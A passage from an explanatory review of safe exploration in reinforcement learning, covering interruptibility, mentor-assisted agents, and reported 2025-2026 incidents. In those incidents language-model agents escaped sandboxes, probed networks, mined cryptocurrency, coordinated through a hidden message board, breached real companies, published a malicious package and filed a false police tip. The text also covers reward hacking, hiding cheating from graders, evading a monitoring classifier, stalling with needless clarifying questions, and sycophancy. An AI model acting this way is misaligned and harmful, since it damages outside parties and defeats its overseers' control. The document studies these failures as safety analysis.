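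These figures apply to the algorithms of 2017, which needed millions of frames to learn a simple game. An agent that learns from fewer trials needs less human supervision, unless it learns to avoid catastrophes so quickly that examples for training the Blocker become scarce. Saunders and colleagues suggested collecting those examples sooner by using an agent that seeks out catastrophes while a person blocks them.

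The need for constant human attention is still a problem in robotics. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), systems that let people correct a learning robot generally require the operator to watch it, decide when to step in and choose the correction. The paper proposes a second learning agent to take over these jobs, with a person as the final safeguard. This would save labor, but the second agent could also miss some mistakes, as the Blocker did.

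### What an agent learns from interruptions

Interventions also affect what the agent learns. Saunders and colleagues wanted this effect and added a penalty to strengthen it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) considers interruptions that should not have this effect. In its example, a warehouse robot receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of bringing in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it receives no reward. The outdoor job therefore averages 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody meant to discourage it from going out.

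An agent might also learn to prevent interruptions, for example by disabling the stop button. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if repeated interruptions don't keep it from learning to act in the way that would be best if no one ever interrupted it again.

Whether an agent has this property can depend on a small detail of its learning algorithm. The classic algorithms Q-learning and Sarsa both estimate the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. For what follows, Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, even if the agent doesn't take it, while Sarsa uses the value of the next action the agent actually takes. Suppose that once the robot is outside, fetching a box is worth 1 and being shut down is worth 0. If a person shuts the robot down half the time, Q-learning still estimates the value of going outside as 1, ignoring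 the discount, while Sarsa estimates it as 0.5.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. They extend the result to an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, in response to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down.

The conditions are a problem when the interruption is meant to prevent a disaster. Someone who stops a robot at the edge of a cliff wants the stop button to work every time, even if the robot never learns what lies beyond the edge. But the Q-learning proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, so the button must sometimes fail. One schedule that satisfies the proof lets the button fail with probability 1/log t at step t, which is about 14% at step 1,000 and 7% at step one million. The designers can make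 these probabilities much smaller, but not zero. The proof also assumes that there are no traps.

Whether an agent should learn from an interruption depends on why the person stepped in. If a person interrupts the warehouse robot because of rain, the outdoor boxes are still just as useful, but a person who grabs the controls just before a collision gives evidence about the agent's last action. *UniIntervene++* describes an earlier robotics method that treats the start of every intervention as a negative reward. This makes sense for the collision, but it would teach the warehouse robot to stay indoors.

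### Asking for help

People would not have to watch an agent all the time if it could recognize when it needed help. Saunders and colleagues also suggested this, but pointed out that the agent would have to catch every new kind of catastrophe. In two papers, from 2024 and 2025, Plaut and colleagues worked out conditions under which an agent can do this. Their agent has no prior experience and is never reset, but it can ask a mentor to show it what the mentor would do in the current situation. Without some help of this kind, the Heaven or Hell problem rules out any guarantee.

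The 2024 paper is only about avoiding catastrophe. As the run gets longer, the agent's total risk beyond the mentor's must approach zero, and so must the share of steps on which it asks for help.

The agent needs a way to apply advice to situations it hasn't asked about. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization, which means that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If the mentor recommends an action in situation x′, taking it in situation x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

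L · ‖x − x′‖

compared with following the mentor's advice for x itself. The second factor is the distance between the two situations. If L is 0.1 and the distance is 0.02, borrowing the advice adds at most 0.2 percentage points of risk. This resembles SafeOpt's limit on slope, except that the agent doesn't need to know L. It does need to measure how far a new situation is from those it has already asked about.

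Plaut and colleagues prove that local generalization alone is not enough to prevent catastrophe. In the worst case, any agent that asks for help on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. To prove this, they divide a line of possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent can't use advice about one section to learn about the rest.

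If L is 1 and there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 questions gets advice about at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the others, and it is wrong about half the time. A wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of getting through the run is below 1 in 50,000.

A positive result requires the mentor's behavior to follow a pattern the agent can learn. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent knows a set of policies that includes the mentor's, and that this set is simple enough to learn from in an ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic. For example, the agent might know that the mentor brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than a certain distance, but not know the distance. For some sets, the proof also requires that the situations the agent meets are not too concentrated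 in any one spot.

The agent then works as follows:

1. It gives each candidate policy a weight and uses the weights to choose an action.
2. It looks for a similar past situation in which the mentor recommended the same action.
3. If there is one close enough, it takes the action. If not, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do.
4. It also asks at random from time to time, and lowers the weight of any policy that disagrees with the answer.

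The weights limit how many times the agent departs from what the mentor would have done, and the check for similar situations limits how much harm each departure can do. The check must be stricter for longer planned runs. When one number describes each situation, the 2025 version of the method sets the maximum distance at 0.01 for 10,000 steps and 0.001 for a million.

### Earning reward as well

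An agent could avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful, so the 2025 paper also considers reward. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent's reward with that of a mentor who starts in the same state and then acts independently. If the mentor reaches Heaven while the agent ends up in Hell, the agent is compared with the mentor in Heaven, even if it does as well as possible in Hell.

They divide the agent's shortfall in reward into two parts. One comes from ending up in worse states than the mentor, and the other from choosing worse actions in the states the agent does reach. An algorithm that avoids catastrophe under the 2024 paper's general definition keeps both parts small, because that definition can also count a move toward worse states as a catastrophe. The main theorem states that both the total shortfall in reward and the number of questions grow no faster than roughly

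T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. The exponent is below 1, so the average shortfall per step and the share of steps with a question both go to zero. Plaut and colleagues believe that this is the first such guarantee for an agent that faces irreversible mistakes and unlimited possible situations.

However, the share of steps on which the agent asks a question can fall very slowly. The formula leaves out constants and smaller factors, and the table shows the results if these come to 1.

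| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Steps with a question, in a million | Steps with a question, in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

When one number describes each situation, the agent soon manages mostly on its own. With 100 numbers, it still asks for help nearly all the time after a billion steps. The bound on the agent's extra risk of catastrophe shrinks at the same rate as its frequency of asking, so it is still about 53% with ten numbers and a million steps. These are worst-case limits, and an agent may do much better in practice. Plaut and colleagues expect that collecting examples beforehand could greatly reduce the number of questions, since the agent would not have to explore the whole space by asking.

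### What the mentor has to provide

The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but the guarantee only brings the agent close to the mentor's level of safety. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, the mentor has only a 37% chance of completing a million steps without one, and an agent that matches the mentor has the same odds. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the use if no such mentor exists.

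The mentor must also follow a fixed policy and answer every question before the agent acts. A surgeon supervising a robot in the same room could often answer in time. Someone supervising a car at highway speed may not, unless the car can safely slow down while it waits. In a field where nobody yet knows which actions are dangerous, there may be no qualified mentor.

The agent also has to recognize every unfamiliar situation, which is difficult. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm relies on perfect measurements of distance and that detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably remains a major open problem. They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. In Road Runner, such an agent would have asked for help at the top of the screen only if its distance measure had shown that corner to be new.

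## Language-model agents whose trials reached real systems

AI companies now use reinforcement learning to train language models that write programs, run them and act on the results. A mistake by such an agent can affect any computer it can reach, so developers run it in a sandbox. In 2025 and 2026, agents from three developers got out of their sandboxes or went through connections left open by mistake. Some of these agents were in training, while others were taking tests, during which a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) do not change.

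### How a language model explores in training

*Let It Flow* (2025), by the ROCK & ROLL & IFLOW & DT Joint Team, describes how one such agent, ROME, learned to write software and carry out other computer tasks. Its reinforcement learning repeats four steps:

1. The model reads a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and writes a command. The sandbox runs the command and returns the output, and the model writes the next one. This continues until the attempt ends, which completes one rollout.
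2. A scoring program gives the whole rollout a single reward, for example by running tests on the repaired program.
3. The learning algorithm changes the weights so that the commands in high-scoring rollouts become more likely.
4. The updated model begins the next batch of rollouts.

Exploration happens in the first step. A language model gives every possible next piece of text a probability and draws one at random, so 16 attempts at the same task will usually differ. Suppose four of the 16 repair the program and receive a reward of 1, while the rest receive 0. A common method compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, here 0.25. The successful attempts are 0.75 above average, so training makes everything in them more likely, including commands that had nothing to do with the repair.

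A language model's exploration changes with reward, unlike the random draws of epsilon-greedy exploration. If one rollout in 100,000 includes a search of the surrounding network, a million rollouts will contain about ten. If a few of those are rewarded, the behavior becomes more common and has more chances to be rewarded again. A language model can also follow one plan for hundreds of commands, which makes it the kind of coherent explorer that Amodei and colleagues expected to reach distant hazards.

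The sandbox takes the simulator's place. ROCK, the program that manages ROME's sandboxes, can reset environments, run tens of thousands of them at once and set network rules for each. If an agent deletes its own files, the damage stays in that sandbox. But the commands still run on real machines, and many tasks need outside resources such as software packages. Resetting a sandbox restores its files but can't undo a message that has already reached another company's server.

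### ROME's network probing and cryptocurrency mining

ROME's developers learned from firewall alerts that their agent's trials had reached real systems. Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. The developers first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside attacker. When the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals, they compared the alert times with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with rollouts in which the agent was running code.

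The agent probed the internal network, opened a remote-access connection to an outside computer, and used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. None of this was requested in the prompts or required by the tasks. Training metrics are a poor way to catch such behavior because tests on a program the agent has repaired give the same score whether or not it also mined cryptocurrency, unless the designers penalize the mining.

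*Let It Flow* attributes the behavior to reinforcement learning and calls it a side effect of letting the agent use tools on its own. The evidence for this is thin, because the developers' account omits how many rollouts were involved, what they scored, and whether they became more frequent. Reward may have strengthened the behavior, or a model trained on text about mining may have produced it occasionally by chance. The developers responded by building tasks with hidden hazards, such as an editing job in which changing protected system files looks like a shortcut. They then created demonstrations that avoid these hazards, for use in later training.

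### Blocked tasks in OpenAI's training runs

OpenAI has published better evidence that reward can strengthen this kind of behavior. In August 2026, it released a technical report on an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some of the events it describes date back to training runs in May.

On May 8, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files stored online, but its sandbox had no internet access. It tried to get online through a shared server that supplied software packages to many sandboxes, but failed. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing database file left a note on the same server asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, using the server as a message board. One agent, whose experiment allowed web access, searched for the file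 on Hugging Face using a user's login credential that was already public. By May 26, agents had reached the internet through the shared server.

After the intrusion, OpenAI reviewed millions of past rollouts, including the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. It found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for going outside the task. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a flaw in the setup, copied the original and was rewarded. Another had to give a post on a practice social media site a particular time, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent searched its surroundings, discovered that it had more control over the machine than OpenAI intended, and used it to change the time, which also earned a reward.

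Such probing became more frequent over part of a training run that contributed to the model that carried out most of the intrusion. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents hardly changed during that run, but serious instances, such as sharing data, became much more common. We would expect these increases if reward reinforced the behavior, but OpenAI reports no comparison run in which the behavior was not rewarded, so other changes during training could have contributed.

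Impossible tasks can disproportionately reinforce cheating. Under the method that compares 16 attempts with their average score, the model learns nothing from an impossible task if every attempt fails honestly, because all of them score 0 and none is above average. If one attempt cheats and scores 1, it is the only one above average and gets all the encouragement from that task. On a solvable task where eight attempts succeed honestly and one cheats, the cheating attempt gets only a ninth of the encouragement.

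### Tests that reached other people's systems

In a test, nobody updates the model's weights, so success doesn't make it more likely to repeat what worked. The agent still has its habits from training and can learn within an attempt from the output of its commands.

The Hugging Face intrusion happened during such a test. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. The company tested GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model trained for persistence and teamwork, both without the safeguards it uses in its products. Some agents looked for the answers instead of solving the tasks. They exploited previously unknown flaws in the shared server to reach the internet, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, ran code on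 41 of the worker systems that serve its datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

The research model had trained while the first message board was in use. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI rebuilt the shared server and closed the routes it knew about, but by July 8 agents had created a new board in a different way. OpenAI thinks training had probably made the agents more likely to think of creating a board, and rebuilding the server could not remove a habit stored in the model's weights.

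Discoveries passed from one attempt to another through the new board. One agent posted the credentials of 14 users there, which made them available to agents in later attempts. So the attempts were not independent trials, even though each had its own sandbox. As a group, the agents gained knowledge and access without any change to the weights.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that turned up three incidents, and Anthropic found a fourth in August. In each incident, the prompt told Anthropic's model, Claude, to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access. Claude did have access, because an outside partner's test environment was misconfigured.

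- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It attacked the company in four separate runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it before PyPI removed it about an hour later. One of them leaked credentials, which Claude used to enter a security company's database.
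- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after trying and failing to abort its task.

The UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on when it tested Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organizations.

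Another test caused trouble without any hacking. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was inventing example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carrying them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a tip form claiming to have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the site gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions ruled out logins, purchases and destructive submissions, but not forms in general. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

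### How the incidents came to light

| Case | Was the model learning? | What the agents affected | What detected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, reported December 2025 | Yes | Internal network, an outside connection, processors used for mining | The cloud provider's firewall |
| OpenAI training runs, May 2026 | Yes | OpenAI's shared package server, a Hugging Face user's credential | An internal team noticed some of it around May 26; OpenAI's later investigation found more |
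| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | No | Hugging Face's production systems, OpenAI's own servers, accounts at other companies | Hugging Face found the breach; an alert inside OpenAI then led to the cause |
| Anthropic's four incidents, January to July 2026 | No | Several organizations' systems and data, PyPI | Anthropic's review of old transcripts |
| UK AI Security Institute test, reported August 2026 | No | Real people and organizations | The institute that ran the test |
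| False police tip, July 2026 | No | A police tip site | Anthropic's search of its test logs |

None of the three developers reports learning of a problem from rewards or test scores. Reading transcripts works better, but only if someone reads enough of them. Anthropic's first review found six affected runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 of those transcripts would have had a 96% chance of including none of the six. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, after the tests had finished. It later searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from training, and found no other case as serious as the four.

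The police tip went unnoticed for 72 days until Anthropic found it on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes submitting a sensitive form as one of four kinds of unintended action, all with minimal real-world impact so far. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

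OpenAI had a warning two weeks before the intrusion. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the shared server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 4, heavy use by the agents brought the server down, and responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, but OpenAI linked the breach to its own agents only on July 20. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But its developers built that monitoring knowing what had happened, and the people who received the June alert had let the test continue.

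### Training a model on hackable environments

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment on whether flawed training can cause this kind of behavior. Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real training environments, each made up of a task, its sandbox and its scoring program. Either a model had already exploited the environment in training, or reviewers had found that it could be exploited.

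The resulting model pursued high scores even when its actions could do harm. In simulated tests, it broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organizations' systems, tampered with its own reward function and gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on the same model before this training and on several of its public models, and none behaved as badly.

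The comparison with the earlier version of the same model is good evidence that training on the hackable environments caused the change. It is weaker evidence about the real incidents, because another language model simulated the result of every command and Anthropic used only environments with known flaws, which are a minority in its normal training. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026, it flagged over 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Human reviewers had also sometimes dismissed correct warnings, which kept flawed environments in use for longer.

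Anthropic had noticed reward hacking before. In February, it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview, a model that had learned to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. It then resumed training from an earlier checkpoint, a saved version of the weights. Restoring a checkpoint can undo what a model has learned, but it can't retract credentials that an agent has already published.

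After the summer's incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It had built a classifier, a program that detects when an agent in a test aggressively probes its surroundings or tries to leave. The classifier acts as a shield by blocking the action, ending the run and alerting a person. For training, Anthropic added a modified version designed to avoid rewarding the model for evading it. By August 31, most training had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or an updated classifier.

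Training needs a different version because the classifier's decisions can affect what the model learns. Suppose 100 attempts leave the sandbox to find an answer, and the classifier catches 90. If training penalizes those 90 and rewards the other ten, the model learns to leave in ways the classifier misses. The same kind of pressure led the Road Runner agent to get past the Blocker. The developer could instead exclude the 90 from the update. This removes the penalty for getting caught, but the model also doesn't learn from those attempts that leaving was wrong, and the other ten still earn a reward. Anthropic has not explained which approach it took or how well it works.

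### Why the agents kept going

The agents reached real systems because their test environments were poorly isolated. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. But sealing an environment is hard when the agent is good at finding flaws. OpenAI's test sandboxes were supposed to have no direct internet access, but the agents got out through a service the sandboxes needed for ordinary work.

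Faulty tasks help explain why the agents tried to get out. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks have never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. They make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Very hard tasks could produce the same pattern as impossible ones, since agents were also more likely to join the board when they had more time to work. This explanation does not fit ROME's mining, because its tasks did not require mining.

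Anthropic now asks its test partners to confirm that every challenge has a solution and to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". A claim may turn out to be false, leaving the agent to work out what to do, while an instruction still applies. Instructions seem to matter a good deal. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products.

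In July, Anthropic blamed its own incidents mainly on false information. It called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude appeared to believe that everything it found was part of a simulation. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic revised this account and attributed Claude's behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness. By biased reasoning, it meant that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and by recklessness, that it was willing to risk harm to finish the task.

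To test for biased reasoning, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs the model had received during its incident, one at a time and without context. The copies classified 79% of them as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had clearly identified only about 1% that way. At one point the model wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be an attack and unacceptable, but it then reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation.

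Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with edited evidence. Just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, adding stronger signs that the system was real raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, the same share as without the added signs. Only an explicit statement that the site was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of replays. These results are stronger evidence of recklessness than the model's own explanations, because they show what the model did when its stated beliefs changed.

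The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when a reminder to stay within the task's scope came last, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model tends to continue what it is already doing. If so, a single warning at the start of an hours-long run may have little effect by the end. The replays can't settle this, because they begin partway through a run and sometimes use another model to imitate the outside world.

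Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often in replays that included hints that the attack was unauthorized. The research model that stopped on its own may have done so by chance, because it carried on in most of its replays.

Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning in Claude's training. It found examples in training rollouts, but they did not become more common as training went on. The probing in OpenAI's run did become more common, so the case that reward taught the behavior is stronger for OpenAI's agents than for Claude.

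Another possible explanation is reward-seeking, which OpenAI defines as a model forming an idea of its grader and doing what it believes the grader rewards. This could explain why agents searched for answers in a test that offered no reward. Some agents in OpenAI's investigation tried to hide their cheating from automated graders, though OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude never tried to conceal what it had done, so reward-seeking probably explains them less well.

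These causes can all contribute to the same incident. A faulty task makes an agent more likely to look for a way out of the sandbox, a gap lets it out, and recklessness or biased reasoning keeps it going once it is outside. Sealing one gap would have prevented some of the harm, but the agent would have been just as willing to use another.

### How far this counts as exploration

The probing in OpenAI's May training runs was exploration in the ordinary sense, because the agents took actions whose results they could not predict and training then updated the model based on the outcomes. The tests fit the term less well because their outcomes did not change the model's weights, although the agents did learn within a run and from the message board.

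Much of the behavior deliberately pursued a task. Within its first 70 actions, Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package, and it spent most of the remaining 1,800 or so trying to do so. It tried many email providers, searched for a phone number it could use to register, and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. Each step involved some trial and error, but the model was not trying the plan simply to learn what would happen.

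More knowledge would have kept the Island Navigation robot out of the water, and it also helped in some of these cases. The research model, for example, stopped when it realized that its target was real. But Opus 4.7 attacked a company even though it knew the company was real. If training has rewarded an agent for copying hidden answers, knowing more about its surroundings would only make the answers easier to find. Such an agent first discovers the shortcut by exploring, then keeps using it because it was rewarded.

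The methods for safe exploration therefore address only part of the problem. A cost limit helps only if someone has thought to count contact with outside systems as a cost and can measure it. Asking for help would have suited the blocked tasks, where the right response was to report that the files were missing. An agent also needs a safe way to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abort its task and couldn't.

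## Learning from live users

The agents in OpenAI's and Anthropic's sandboxes reached real systems because a barrier failed. Some companies deliberately omit the barrier and use online learning, updating a model from its interactions with real users while it is in service. The company gets data that no simulator can supply, but its customers bear the consequences of the model's exploration.

Most language models don't learn this way. As *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out, developers usually train a model and then release it as a fixed product, which gains nothing from the work it does. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, instead releases new versions of some of its models several times a day. Its loop has six steps:

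1. Cursor serves a checkpoint to its users.
2. The editor records what they do with the model's output, such as keeping or rejecting it.
3. A program turns these reactions into rewards.
4. The learning algorithm adjusts the model's weights.
5. Cursor tests the new version.
6. If the results are good, Cursor releases it and the loop starts again.

### Cursor Tab

Cursor first used this method on Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

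They explain the reward with a simplified example. Suppose Tab should make a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximizes reward will make no suggestion below that point. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to further edits elsewhere in the code.

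The learning algorithm is mathematically valid only when it learns from suggestions made by the same version of the model that it is updating. After each update, Cursor therefore has to release the new version to users and collect new data, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

Cursor trained the model itself to make fewer weak suggestions, rather than adding a filter to hide them. In 2022, Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a competing product, used such a filter, which works much like a shield. A small separate model scored each suggestion, and Copilot skipped those below 15%. Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate, so programmers accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If the old acceptance rate was 30%, the number they rejected fell from 70 to about 49 for every 100 suggestions the old model would have shown.

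Exploration is fairly safe in Tab. Nothing enters the code until the programmer presses a key, so most mistakes only distract the programmer for a moment.

### Composer's five-hour loop

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, can do more damage because it edits files and runs commands. Most of its training takes place in simulation. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes running each rollout in a separate virtual machine, with a service that controls internet access.

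In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain why Cursor adds live training. A company can simulate a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but the person who instructs Composer and reacts to its work is much harder to simulate. Another model can play the user, but its errors then carry over into training, which is another example of the reality gap.

In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions with the current checkpoint, derives rewards from them, and adjusts all the weights. It then checks for serious declines on tests that include CursorBench, a benchmark based on its own engineers' coding sessions. The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* still describes releasing an improved checkpoint multiple times a day.

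Cursor measured the benefit with an A/B test, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one. For Composer 1.5, it reported these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These gains are modest, and Cursor published no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures closely resemble the user reactions it trains on. They are good evidence that training improved what the reward measures, but they could easily fail to reveal a fault that the reward doesn't capture.

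Live training can't replace simulation. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks explains that the algorithm can compare 16 or 128 attempts at the same task in a simulator, but a live request produces only one attempt. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, adds that the model has to be good before live training begins, because people won't use a bad one and so won't give feedback. Cursor therefore teaches reasoning and tool use in simulation, much as Amodei and colleagues recommended in 2016, and uses live training to refine the result.

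With only one attempt per request, the reward signal is noisy, so each update has to average over a large batch. Rare disasters hardly affect the average. Suppose a habit raises the reward by 0.01 points per request but deletes a user's files once in a million requests. Training will still strengthen the habit unless the penalty for each deletion is more than 10,000 points.

### Two reward hacks in production

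Jackson and colleagues report two cases in which Composer learned to exploit a flaw in its live reward. The first involved tool calls, the structured commands an agent uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid the negative reward by making an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail.

Training can make a model produce more broken calls even when those examples are discarded and get no reward. Suppose a valid attempt at a hard task succeeds 20% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. Its average reward is −0.6, so training makes valid attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all the model's choices add up to 1, broken calls become more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

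When honest failures carry a penalty, discarding an attempt therefore leaves the agent better off than if it had failed honestly. Similarly, in sandboxed training, if a developer excludes every rollout in which a classifier catches an escape attempt, trying to escape could become a way for the agent to avoid penalties on tasks it expects to fail.

In the second, less obvious hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it didn't write. The overcautious agent on Island Navigation had found a similar solution. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a correction, the share of sessions with edits would have collapsed. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring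 and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues consider reward hacking a bigger risk in live training, because the model can exploit any flaw in the production system, from data collection to reward calculation. But they argue that the model is less likely to get away with it. In a simulator, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will object, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

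Cursor's own examples only partly support this. Users did receive the broken tool calls, but the system discarded those examples, so the bug reports never reached the training process. In the second case, the company caught the problem by monitoring edit rates, while the reward, which was supposed to represent the users, still encouraged the behavior.

Simulated training also produces unwanted behavior. During Composer 2's training, the model began writing long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at times it used only the terminal and ignored its other tools. The developers added rewards to correct this before release. In training on live users, people would have been using the flawed intermediate versions.

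### How a training mistake becomes an incident

A flaw in a live reward can turn into harm as follows:

1. The model tries something bad that happens to score well, or that escapes a penalty.
2. The next update makes it more common. The tests don't cover it, so the company releases the new checkpoint.
3. Every user of that checkpoint gets the same weights and therefore the same fault.
4. Users' reactions become the next batch of training data. If the reward favors the fault, the following checkpoint has more of it.
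5. This continues until someone notices, finds the cause and restores an earlier version.

The third step makes a model's mistakes less varied than those of a large group of people. A thousand copies of one checkpoint may introduce the same security hole in a thousand companies' software, whereas separate programmers would introduce different ones. An attacker who finds the hole once can use it against all of those companies.

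A simple formula gives the number of incidents to expect:

expected incidents = requests per hour × fault rate × hours until detection and rollback

The fault rate is the share of requests in which the fault occurs. Tab's 400 million requests a day come to about 16.7 million an hour. A fault with a rate of one in a million will occur about 17 times an hour and 400 times a day. If it appears on a Friday evening and nobody rolls it back for 60 hours, it will occur about 1,000 times.

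This assumes that the fault rate stays constant, but it may grow in a live loop. Suppose Cursor updates Tab every two hours and each update makes the fault 20% more common. The first day then produces about 1,300 incidents instead of 400, and the first two days together produce about 13,000 instead of 800. So frequent updates help only if the company also detects faults quickly.

Tests before release rarely catch a fault this uncommon. A test of 3,000 tasks has about a 0.3% chance of containing one example. In about 11 minutes, live traffic on Tab's scale provides the 3 million trials required by the rule of three, but someone still has to recognize the fault when it occurs.

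The formula counts incidents without weighing their severity, so 400 silly suggestions a day, which would hardly matter, count the same as 400 deleted databases. The fault rate and the time to detection also depend on the kind of fault, as OpenAI found with a model that its users liked.

### GPT-4o's sycophancy, April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, much more slowly. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates in about a year, each after tests, hands-on review and a small A/B test. The update of April 25, 2025 made the model noticeably sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their good. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

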